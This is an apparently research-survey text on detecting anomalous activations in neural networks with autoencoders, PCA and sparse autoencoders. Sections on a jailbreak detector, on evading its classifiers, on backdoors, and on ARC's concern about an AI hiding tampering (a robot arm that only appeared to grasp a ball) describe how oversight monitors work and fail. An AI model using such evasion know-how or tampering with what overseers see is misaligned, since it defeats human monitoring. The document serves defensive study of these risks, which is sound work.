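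To show this on real data, they trained an autoencoder on 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of only two numbers. They searched the space of codes for points with low error and decoded one far from the training digits. The image resembled none of the three digits, but its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on a normal digit was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on a normal image was 1.61. Because both codes were so narrow, these results cannot be explained by the autoencoders copying their inputs.

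These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often ordinary anomalies fall into them. The blind spots also varied with the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some appeared and disappeared between passes through the training data. An operator with only trusted data could easily miss them.

An autoencoder can fail to detect anomalies even when nobody has searched for examples that fool it. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on a data set of 47,000 simulated sprays of particles from top quarks, using 8 measurements of each spray. The anomalies were sprays containing hypothetical dark-matter particles. AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the network became better at reconstructing normal sprays. Reducing the bottleneck from six units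 to as few as two made no difference. An operator with no anomalies to test on would have seen only the falling training error and could have mistaken it for better detection.

**Simple or small anomalies.** Autoencoders tend to reconstruct outliers well when the outliers are simpler than the training data, which the CMS Collaboration calls complexity bias. The blurred photographs are an example. Complexity bias may also explain a result from Osada and colleagues, whose plain autoencoder, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 1.000 on random noise but only 0.078 on pictures of towers. They did not test whether the tower pictures were simpler than the training photographs.

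The error also depends on the activation's length, as it does for PCA. The two-group autoencoder has no constant terms, so shrinking an activation shrinks its error in proportion. For example, $(3,3)$ and $(0.3,0.3)$ point in the same unfamiliar direction, but their errors are 4.2 and 0.42. Bouman and Heskes credit this explanation to Zhou's *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Zhou's remedies include compressing the code as far as possible and using a normalised distance between the original and the reconstruction.

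### Changing the training objective

Some methods penalise the autoencoder for reconstructing too much. Yamaç and colleagues add a disturbance such as blur or noise to a normal image, then train the network to return the clean version and keep its output far from the disturbed one. This raised the average AUROC on degraded photographs from 0.504 to 0.929. The test included blur and noise, which were also used in training, but AUROC was 0.946 on rain and 0.967 on underwater haze, which were not.

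The CMS Collaboration's method doesn't require guessing what anomalies look like. It assigns higher probability to inputs with lower reconstruction error $E(x)$, using $p(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$. During training, it draws random samples from this distribution and measures how far they are from the real training data. If the network reconstructs an unfamiliar region well, samples tend to land there and raise the loss. The resulting detector separated the dark-matter sprays well, even when every hidden layer was wider than the input. But each spray had only eight measurements, and adequate sampling would be much harder for activations with thousands of entries.

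### Adding a distance in the code

A cheaper reply leaves training alone and changes the score. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the average trusted code:

$$S(a)=\alpha\, d_M(g(a))+\beta\, E(a)$$

Here $E(a)$ is the reconstruction error. Each of the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is one divided by its term's standard deviation on held-out normal inputs, so neither term dominates just because of its units.

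For a linear autoencoder, the Mahalanobis distance in the code equals the Mahalanobis distance along the directions PCA keeps, because stretching or rotating the code doesn't change it. The combined score therefore restores the information that the PCA residual leaves out and behaves much like the full Mahalanobis distance. The table applies both terms to the two-group example, where trusted codes lie near 5 and −5, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.

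| Activation | Code | Reconstruction error | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), normal | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| (30, 0) | 30 | 0 | 6.0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Reconstruction error detects $(3,3)$ and code distance detects $(30,0)$. Neither detects $(1,0)$, which lies in the gap between the two groups. Its code is closer to the overall mean than any normal code is, so it looks especially typical under a single Gaussian. A density estimate that allowed for several clusters would catch $(1,0)$, but no score based only on the code and the error can catch an anomaly that matches normal inputs on both.

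Denouden and colleagues tested the combination on MNIST, training each autoencoder on one digit and treating the other nine as anomalies. The table gives AUROC when the normal digit is 2.

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

As the code widens, the error alone becomes less useful, but the combined score remains useful until the code is very wide. At the code size that worked best for the error alone, the combined score improved AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It made almost no difference for the digit 1 and reduced AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5, where the code had only two numbers.

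Osada and colleagues build a similar check into the reconstruction. They use a normalising flow, an invertible network whose code has as many dimensions as its input, so any reconstruction error comes from numerical imprecision. Before decoding, they shift the code by an amount that depends on how far its length is from the typical length. With TinyImageNet photographs as normal data, the shift raised average AUROC from 0.799 to 0.974. It made no difference on one set of images altered to fool a classifier (0.924 with and without it), because their codes had typical lengths.

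### The safety-pattern autoencoder

A large model's activations across all layers form a very long vector, which is hard to learn from a few hundred examples. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) shorten this vector before applying an autoencoder. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The revised paper, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), adds a sixth attack and uses harder safe prompts in its main test.

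The detector first trains a linear classifier at each layer to estimate, from the activation at the last input token, the probability that the request is unsafe. The training data are 100 pairs of safe and unsafe requests with matching generated images. The unsafe requests are open requests for harmful help, without a jailbreak. The detector keeps the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate on held-out pairs and lists their probabilities in a vector. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, this reduces 131,072 numbers to at most 32.

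An autoencoder with a three-layer encoder and a matching decoder then learns to reconstruct these vectors for 320 safe inputs, and its squared reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Liang and colleagues expected jailbreaks to distort the model's final output but leave traces of the unsafe request in earlier layers. On average, the probabilities for jailbreaks were indeed higher than those for safe inputs and lower than those for openly unsafe ones.

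The main test used six attacks and 400 safe prompts from MM-Vet2, a set of demanding visual questions. Some attacks disguise the request, for example as a flowchart, while others make small, calculated changes to the image. MML, the hardest to detect, hides the request in scrambled or mirrored text that the model has to decode.

| Model | Average AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC on MML | MML caught at 1% false alarms |
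|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 49% | 0.965 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 76% | 0.925 | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 72% | 0.880 | 0% |

The strongest competing method averaged 0.823, 0.941 and 0.829 on the same models. The failure on MML is compatible with its high AUROC because the MML scores are close together. In the first version's results for LLaVA, they all lie between 0.44 and 0.54, while the scores of safe MM-Vet2 prompts reach 0.75. Most safe prompts score far below every MML attack, but more than 1% score above all of them.

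The choice of safe prompts also affects the results. In the first version, AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models when the safe prompts came from SEED-Bench, but 0.968 to 0.982 when they came from MM-Vet2. Both sets are harmless, yet the average error on LLaVA was 0.01 for SEED-Bench and 0.11 for MM-Vet2. Questions about art, computer science and mathematics averaged between 0.03 and 0.11 on the same model, well below the attacks, which each averaged at least 0.48.

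In an ablation, Liang and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with a rule that flags an input if the probability at any layer exceeds the 95th percentile for safe inputs, and average AUROC fell to between 0.857 and 0.875. This is a weak baseline, because checking many layers separately accumulates false alarms. Their ablations do not include the average of the probabilities or the Mahalanobis distance of the vector. Since attacks tend to raise the probabilities, either of these simpler scores might do nearly as well as the autoencoder, so the benefit of reconstruction remains uncertain.

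Removing the classifiers lowered performance far more. When the first version's autoencoder had to reconstruct raw activations from all layers, average AUROC was between 0.151 and 0.483, so safe test inputs tended to have larger errors than attacks. A likely reason is that 320 examples are too few for such long vectors. The safe test prompts also came from a different collection than the training prompts, and raw activations reflect many differences between collections that have nothing to do with safety.

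### What the detector can still call unknown

Choosing the vector in advance limits the claim that the detector can catch unknown attacks. The detector is trained without jailbreaks, so the six attack methods are new to it, but the classifiers have already been trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful requests. The detector is therefore catching new ways of presenting a known kind of harm. Adding unsafe examples to the autoencoder's training data brought no consistent gain, perhaps because the classifiers already supply that information.

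This detector misses any anomaly that leaves the safety probabilities unchanged, however strange the rest of the activation is. Each classifier responds to a single direction in its layer, so changes along any other direction do not affect the probabilities. A backdoor that makes the model answer a harmless request with gibberish might not change any of them. Camera tampering might not either, since a faked image of a safe diamond need not look like a harmful request.

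The short vector may also make deliberate evasion easier. An attacker who knew the classifiers would only have to keep a few dozen probabilities looking normal, while the rest of the activations could change freely. Liang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

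## Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction error

The autoencoders described so far have a short code so that they cannot just copy their input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code longer than the activation, often many times longer, but only a few of its entries are active for any one input. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to break activations into parts that people can understand. Each entry of the code is called an SAE latent, and people can often describe what activates it, such as mentions of business acquisitions. Researchers can turn an SAE into an anomaly detector in several ways, many of which ignore the reconstruction error.

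### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation $a$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes a code $z$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is larger than $d$, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat{a}=W_d z+b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the columns together are known as the dictionary. The reconstruction is a fixed offset $b_d$ plus a weighted sum of the columns whose latents are active. Training minimises the average of

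$$L=\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j$$

The first term measures reconstruction error, the second penalises activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The columns are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the code smaller. Chen and colleagues point out that a given $\lambda$ has different effects in different models. The error term grows with the square of the activations' size, while the penalty grows linearly, so a model with larger activations needs a larger $\lambda$ for an equally sparse code.

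The penalty also causes some error on every input. Suppose an activation has strength $f$ along one column and no other active column overlaps it. The loss for that latent, $(f-z)^2+\lambda z$, is lowest at $z=f-\lambda/2$, so the best code understates the true strength by $\lambda/2$. With $n$ active latents on perpendicular columns, the penalty alone contributes a squared error of $n\lambda^2/4$. An ordinary text that activates many latents will therefore have a larger error than one that activates few.

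The top-k variant keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output, sets the rest to zero and trains on squared error with no sparsity penalty. It chooses $k$ decoder columns for each input, whereas a PCA detector uses the same $k$ directions for every input. The SAE's reconstructions therefore lie on a very large collection of low-dimensional flat surfaces, one for each possible choice of columns.

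The error vector is $e=a-\hat{a}$. To compare SAEs across layers and models, researchers divide the squared error by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{normalised error}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert a_i-\hat{a}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always returning the mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), a top-k SAE with 32 of 4,096 latents active has a normalised error of 0.129 on activations centred and scaled to length 1. The typical error vector is then about 0.36 times as long as the activation ($\sqrt{0.129}$), which is far from negligible.

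### Three scores from one SAE

Papers on "SAE-based" detection may use any of these scores:

- **Reconstruction error** is the length of $e$, with or without normalisation.
- **The count of new latents** is the number of latents that are active on the new input but were never active on trusted data.
- **Code distance** measures how far the new code lies from trusted codes, for example from their mean.

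Suppose activations have three entries and an SAE trained on broad text has four latents, with columns $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(-1,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$. Trusted activations lie close to $(4,2,0)$. The example ignores offsets and the effect of the penalty.

| Activation | Code | Error | New latents | Distance from mean trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0), trusted | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
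| (4, 2, 3) | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −2, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| (2, 4, 0) | (2, 4, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

Only the error detects $(4,2,3)$, which has a component in a direction that no column covers. The SAE reconstructs $(4,-2,0)$ with zero error because it learned the necessary column from broad text, but no trusted activation uses that column, so only the two latent scores detect the anomaly. The activation $(2,4,0)$ combines familiar latents in unfamiliar proportions, so only code distance changes.

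The count of new latents depends heavily on how much trusted data the operator has. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents that each activate on one in 100,000 ordinary tokens. After 10,000 trusted tokens, about 90% of them will not have activated yet. A harmless new text of 200 tokens would activate about 18 "new" latents, only because the trusted sample was small.

Some latents almost never activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in its tests, compared with 7% in its largest SAE with them. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that supposedly dead latents still activate occasionally. If the SAE was trained only on trusted data, the latents that trusted data never activate are the dead ones, and they have learned little that would make their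 activity meaningful.

### The case for using the error

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is roughly a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength, and that only a few are present at a time. If an input contains a feature missing from the dictionary, its activation is

$$a=a_{\text{known}}+f\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction of the missing feature, with length 1, and $f$ is its strength. The SAE can reconstruct the known part but can only imitate $v$ with columns that point in similar directions. If the best imitation lies at an angle $\theta$ to $v$, the remaining error is $f\sin\theta$. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to the missing direction, for example, leaves an error of $0.6f$.

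A dictionary with thousands of columns could usually produce $v$ exactly by combining enough of them. The penalty discourages such combinations, and a top-k SAE cannot use more than $k$ columns. Sparsity therefore limits what the SAE can reconstruct, as the narrow bottleneck does in an ordinary autoencoder. If camera tampering or a backdoor depends on a feature that never occurs in ordinary processing, the error should rise even if nobody knew in advance what to look for.

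An SAE trained with a sparsity penalty can also respond to an unfamiliar activation by using more latents, which keeps the error down. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore expect unfamiliar inputs to produce a large error, many active latents, or both. A top-k SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so that number cannot indicate an unfamiliar input.

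The argument holds only if the dictionary covers the features of ordinary inputs. Otherwise, a large error may come from an ordinary feature that the SAE never learned.

### Errors on ordinary text

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors on ordinary text affect a network more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, so the SAE errors affected directions that the model uses.

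Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this result but argued that the comparison was unfair because Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, unlike real activations. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance. At equal distance, these changes generally affected the output about as much as SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

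SAE errors thus seem to affect the model roughly as much as ordinary variation of the same size. This partly helps a detector, because the error contains information that matters to the network. But reconstructions of ordinary web text lack this information, so its absence does not indicate an anomaly.

The size of the error is also a poor guide to how much of the computation the SAE has missed. Lee and Heimersheim examined end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors that barely change the model's predictions.

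### How predictable the error is

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ordinary reconstruction errors are highly systematic, so the operator cannot treat them as random background noise. They collected about 247,000 activations from general text for each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and ran them through published SAEs. They then fitted linear functions that predict the error from the original activation, using 150,000 activations for fitting and the rest for testing.

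| What they predicted | Share of variance explained on new activations |
|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | 70% to 95% |
| Error vector | 15% to 72% |

The ranges cover SAEs of different widths and sparsity. Engels and colleagues summarize them as over 90% for the error's length and about half for the error vector. Predictions of length were weak in the first few layers, strong through most of the network and weaker again at the end. Token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's own prediction loss were all much worse predictors, especially in later layers. Dividing the error by the activation's length, which helped PCA on image classifiers, would therefore leave much of this pattern in place.

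Missing features would explain why the error's length is so predictable. Each feature the dictionary lacks adds to the squared error whenever it is present, and a linear function of the activation can estimate its strength. But Engels and colleagues worked with ordinary text, so although the error does respond to missing features, as argued above, many of those features must be ordinary.

Reconstruction error shrinks as SAEs grow, but large SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly the same tokens that small ones do. In middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function cannot predict stays roughly constant as the SAE widens at a given level of sparsity. A better search for sparse codes at test time reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%.

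### Why predictable errors make a poor alarm

Suppose squared errors on ordinary tokens are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A threshold with 5% false alarms would be about 133. An anomaly that adds 25 to the error of a typical token scores 125 and raises no alarm, because the threshold has to allow for ordinary tokens with larger errors. If a linear function of the activations explains 90% of the variance in these errors, an ordinary token's score depends mostly on its position along a single direction, and the detector flags ordinary tokens that lie far along it.

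An operator could try subtracting the predicted error from the measured error. In the example, the standard deviation of the remainder is 6.3 ($20\sqrt{0.1}$), so the threshold falls to about 10 above the prediction and the anomaly is easy to detect. This works only if the anomaly does not also raise the prediction. Engels and colleagues studied the limits of SAEs and did not test such a detector.

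A reconstruction error can be predictable and still be useful as an anomaly score. PCA's error vector is an exact linear function of the activation, but it is still small for normal inputs because PCA keeps the directions in which they vary most. An SAE's error is not guaranteed to be small for normal inputs. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn large sets of directions that ordinary text uses.

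### What the dictionary was trained on

The meaning of a large error also depends on which activations the SAE was trained on. In the three-entry example, an SAE trained on broad text reconstructed $(4,-2,0)$ exactly. An SAE trained only on trusted activations would not need the column $(0,-1,0)$ to reconstruct them. Without that column, it would return $(4,0,0)$, and the error would be 2 instead of 0.

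Most published SAEs are trained on a wide range of text. If the trusted data are all cooking questions, a question about tax law may still have a small reconstruction error, because the dictionary has columns for tax and law. This helps an operator who wants to ignore changes of topic, but a harmful request composed of common features will also have a small error. In that case, the count of new latents or the code distance is a more natural choice, since the operator can compute both relative to the trusted data without retraining the SAE.

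A developer may have an SAE trained on a model before it was fine-tuned. That SAE cannot have learned the features of a backdoor added during fine-tuning, whereas an SAE trained on the altered model might learn them if its training text included the trigger. But fine-tuning can change activations on every input, so all reconstruction errors may rise. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using trusted inputs processed by the fine-tuned model.

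When an SAE is trained on **trusted data alone**, a large error comes closest to showing that an input contains something absent from that data, but the SAE may have too little to learn from. Chen and colleagues train SAEs with 16,384 latents on about 206,000 safe activations per model, or about 13 per latent, whereas Engels and colleagues used about 100 million tokens to train their own SAEs to convergence. A narrow set of trusted inputs needs fewer features than general text, but an SAE trained on so few examples may still fit them much better than new inputs of the same kind, so the operator again needs held-out inputs to set the threshold.

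Reconstruction error can rise merely because a text is longer than the passages the SAE was trained on. Joseph Bloom trained a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small on web text cut into passages of 128 tokens. On 1,024-token passages from the same collection, reconstruction errors follow a reasonable trend up to about the 128th token and then rise steeply, especially in the early layers. The number of active latents also rises sharply, and replacing activations with reconstructions damages the model's predictions much more.

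The longer passages come from the same source and cover the same range of subjects, yet a detector built on these SAEs would flag the later part of almost any long document. An operator can avoid these false positives by training the SAEs on longer passages or setting a separate threshold for each position. Other harmless differences between the SAEs' training text and the text they are used on may be harder to anticipate.

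### Typos and jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues come closest to testing the error on unfamiliar text, although their main score combines it with the latents. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and trained SAEs on the same stories. The stories contain essentially no typos, so misspelt text is unfamiliar to both the model and the SAE. Their "energy score" is

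$$F(a)=\frac{\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_j z_j\log\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

where $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data and $p_j$ is the share of training examples on which latent $j$ is active. The second term gives rare latents more weight. The weight is 4.6 for a latent active on 1% of examples, zero for one active on half of them and negative for one active more often than that.

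The table shows the AUROC of different scores for separating clean stories from stories with typos. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best, most clearly when typos were less common. At 20% typos, its correlation with Mahalanobis distance was only −0.07, so the two scores may detect different things. But the comparison doesn't include either term of the energy score on its own. The latents could account for much of the result, since the number of distinct active latents rose by nearly 30% when every word contained a typo.

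Harmless changes of style also raised the score. Clean stories averaged 527.9 and stories with typos in half their words averaged 568.7, but passages of Shakespeare averaged 600.4. Scores for clean and typo-filled stories overlapped more on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model whose training data probably contained many typos. The average there rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of words.

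For jailbreaks, Suresh and colleagues scored only the latents. They tested 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, of which 4,571 succeeded. Among the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Part of this gap arises because they selected the latents using the outcomes. A one-class support vector machine based on the number of additional active latents classified 67.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful".

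This test compares two groups of attempted jailbreaks, so it does not measure how well an operator could separate jailbreaks from harmless requests. It comes closer than the typo test to isolating a difference in mechanism, because the prompts are of the same general kind but the model responds to them differently. Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give successful jailbreaks the average code of unsuccessful ones, and compliance on new prompts fell from 46% to 7%. This suggests that the codes matter for refusal, but it doesn't establish that reconstruction error would have detected the attacks.

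### Image classes

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) detect unfamiliar images in vision transformers using only SAE latents, and say they do not use reconstruction loss. They train a top-k SAE, with 128 of 7,680 latents active, on a classifier's activations for ImageNet's training images. For each class, they average the codes and keep the 15% of latents with the highest averages. A new image's score depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how its activity is divided among those latents and the average for the class that the classifier predicts. The divergence compares proportions, so the total amount of activity does not affect it.

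Unfamiliar images tended to activate the same main latents as the class they were mistaken for, but less strongly and with activity spread more evenly. Counting new latents could easily miss this pattern. The table gives averages over five collections of unfamiliar images, and catch rates are measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Score | AUROC | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAE codes, divergence | 0.873 | 59% |
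| SAE codes, straight-line distance | 0.853 | 55% |
| SAE codes, cosine | 0.814 | 43% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.872 | 56% |
| ViM | 0.865 | 53% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.887 | 61% |

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice to use an SAE. The divergence score catches more anomalies than ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but cosine distance catches far fewer. Oh and colleagues report the best average catch rate for their method in their main comparison, which leaves out Mahalanobis++. They tested Mahalanobis++ separately, and its average over the five collections is slightly better on both measures, so scaling activations to length 1 helped at least as much as training an SAE.

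Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also score the latents and discard the decoder after training. They train a top-k SAE at each of several layers, then score an input by averaging, across layers, the cosine similarity between its code and the mean code of its predicted class. On a vision transformer, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.924 over eight collections of unfamiliar images and caught 74% of anomalies, compared with 0.894 and 65% for Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it performed about as well as ViM, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.893 and a catch rate of 70% against 71%.

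Cosine did much better here than in the work of Oh and colleagues, although the two tests use different image collections. Information from several layers accounts for part of the gain. In Karmacharya and colleagues' tests, a nearest-neighbour detector gained even more from intermediate layers than their own method did. Another advantage of the SAE is that an operator can inspect the latents behind an alarm. In the same study, GPT-5.5 labelled each latent from the 25 training images that activated it most. The error vector has no such labels, because it consists of whatever the dictionary failed to represent.

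### Topic restriction

A company may want a chatbot to answer questions on one subject and refuse or redirect all others. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, detect off-topic text from the latents of Gemma 2 models, again without using reconstruction error. They use existing SAEs, one per layer, and average each latent's activity over the text. After removing latents that are common in all kinds of text, they keep the ten most active at each layer. They estimate from on-topic examples how often each latent at one layer occurs together with each latent at the next. A text gets a high score if its combinations are rare in those examples.

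A simpler version of their method comes close to the count of new latents. It checks how many of a text's ten latents at each layer also appeared in the on-topic examples. Its AUROC averaged 0.845 over 12 pairs of topics. Checking pairs of latents in neighbouring layers instead raised the average to 0.916, so familiar latents can still reveal an unfamiliar topic when they occur in new combinations.

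Using SAE latents also improved detection in this setting. On four splits of a news collection, a detector that tracked sequences of latents through the layers averaged 0.912, compared with 0.753 when it tracked the largest entries of the raw activations. The raw-activation baseline is weak, since single entries seldom have a clear meaning, and Shaheen and Mendelson did not compare their method with Mahalanobis distance or the SAE's own reconstruction error.

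Shaheen and Mendelson mainly compared the latent score with a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the permitted topic and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to a text. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the latent score did better on the news splits, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 against 0.73 to 0.82. It did worse on CLINC150, a set of short requests in 150 narrow categories, where its AUROC was 0.739 against 0.866. They attribute this to latents too coarse to separate such specific requests. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the latent score's AUROC on CLINC150 rose to 0.836, close to the other method's 0.849.

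Some of the detector's mistakes on news articles were reasonable. When business news was the permitted topic, the technology articles it accepted with the lowest anomaly scores were mainly about company earnings and markets. The latents that explained these low scores also related to finance, so the scores tracked the article's subject more closely than its label.

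## Unfamiliar mechanism or unfamiliar content

A large reconstruction error shows only that the compressor rebuilt an activation badly. To conclude that the network is using a new mechanism, an operator needs four premises:

1. The trusted data cover the network's normal mechanisms.
2. A new mechanism leaves activations unlike the trusted ones.
3. The compressor rebuilds those activations badly.
4. Harmless novelty does not raise the error as much.

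The detector misses anomalies if a new mechanism produces ordinary activations, or if the compressor reconstructs unusual activations well. Gaps in the trusted data and harmless novelty cause false alarms.

### Coverage of the trusted data

Mark Xu of ARC defends the premise about coverage in an interview with Filan (2023). Suppose the trusted data are a million random draws from the same source as later inputs. Any mechanism that operates much more often than once in a million inputs would probably appear in them. A detector could therefore flag every mechanism absent from the trusted data and still raise a false alarm on only about one input in a million.

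This estimate is too optimistic if there are many rare mechanisms. Suppose 10,000 harmless mechanisms each account for one input in a million. The trusted sample has a 37% chance of missing any given one, so about 0.37% of later inputs would use a harmless mechanism that the sample lacks. A detector that flagged all of these inputs would raise about 3,700 false alarms per million inputs.

Later inputs seldom come from exactly the same source as earlier ones. Xu gives the example of a model whose training data contains no dates as late as 2024. When people use the model in 2024, the dates break a pattern that held throughout training, and a detector that flags such changes will flag harmless inputs.

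The trusted data must also exclude bad mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues note that people have to trust the mechanisms behind these inputs as well as the outputs, but outputs are much easier to check. Suppose an unnoticed bad mechanism shifts 5% of the trusted activations by 10 units along some direction. This adds 4.75 to the variance in that direction ($0.05\times0.95\times10^2$). PCA may then keep the direction, in which case the shift will no longer affect the residual.

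### Traces in the activations

ARC argues that tampering probably involves different intermediate results even when the output is the same, and this is the main reason to expect a trace. In *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Neyman expects the same kind of difference in the activations if a more advanced AI exploits such loopholes on purpose.

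Keenan and colleagues also argue that a mechanism that stays hidden should rely mainly on weight changes that leave normal predictions intact. If it changed the weights on which those predictions depend most, the predictions would get worse and ordinary testing would probably expose the mechanism. This is a reason to think that hidden mechanisms are separate from normal ones, but it does not guarantee that the difference appears in the activations at any particular layer.

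Even when a new mechanism changes the activations, the change can be too small for the score to detect. Neyman notes that simple outlier detection treats all directions as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. Suppose a score adds up squared deviations along 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. Normal inputs score about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A new mechanism that shifts the activation by five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to the score. A detector using only that direction would separate these inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, but the total score has an AUROC of about 0.65.

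The trace may also be nonlinear. Neyman's example of a simple nonlinear feature is the product of three entries of the activation. Suppose the trusted activations are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, equally often, so that the product is always 1. At $(-1,-1,-1)$ the product is −1, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 3, the same as for every trusted activation.

ARC hopes to avoid both problems by first finding the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data, then looking for outliers in those features alone. Reconstruction-error detectors don't identify these features, so they can't distinguish directions that matter to the output from those that don't.

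### Rebuilding activations from a new mechanism

This premise is strongest for PCA, because the components it keeps normally lie within the span of the centred trusted activations. Anything a new mechanism adds perpendicular to that span then ends up entirely in the residual. Nonlinear autoencoders don't guarantee this, but their limited capacity makes a large error likely.

A new mechanism may combine familiar directions in a new way. PCA can reconstruct many such combinations exactly, and autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalies better than normal inputs.

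Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may reconstruct new combinations of concepts less accurately, which is an advantage for anomaly detection. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes artificial data built from three concepts. In training, the first concept occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first never occurs with the third. Even SAEs trained with full supervision failed to reconstruct the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for a code for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder, recovered all three concepts.

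An SAE's reconstruction error can rise when every concept is familiar and only the combination is new. This helps detect a new mechanism if one produced the combination, but harmless text can also combine familiar concepts in new ways.

### Harmless novelty

Xu defends the last premise by arguing that networks often handle new inputs with old methods. A network that has learned to add can use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen. An AI journalist can cover its first coup as it covers any other event, by describing what its cameras show and sending the text to the newspaper. If the network represents new content through familiar abstractions, its activations may stay close to the trusted ones.

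But activations depend on what the network is writing about as well as the mechanism it is using. To write about a coup, the network has to represent the coup somewhere, and later layers read that information from the residual stream. A compressor fitted to activations from reports of council meetings may have discarded the directions that represent coups.

Typos show how hard it is to find novelty that affects only the content. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, typos raised anomaly scores and also lowered the model's accuracy. When 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contained a typo, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. A higher anomaly score on such text may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model processes it.

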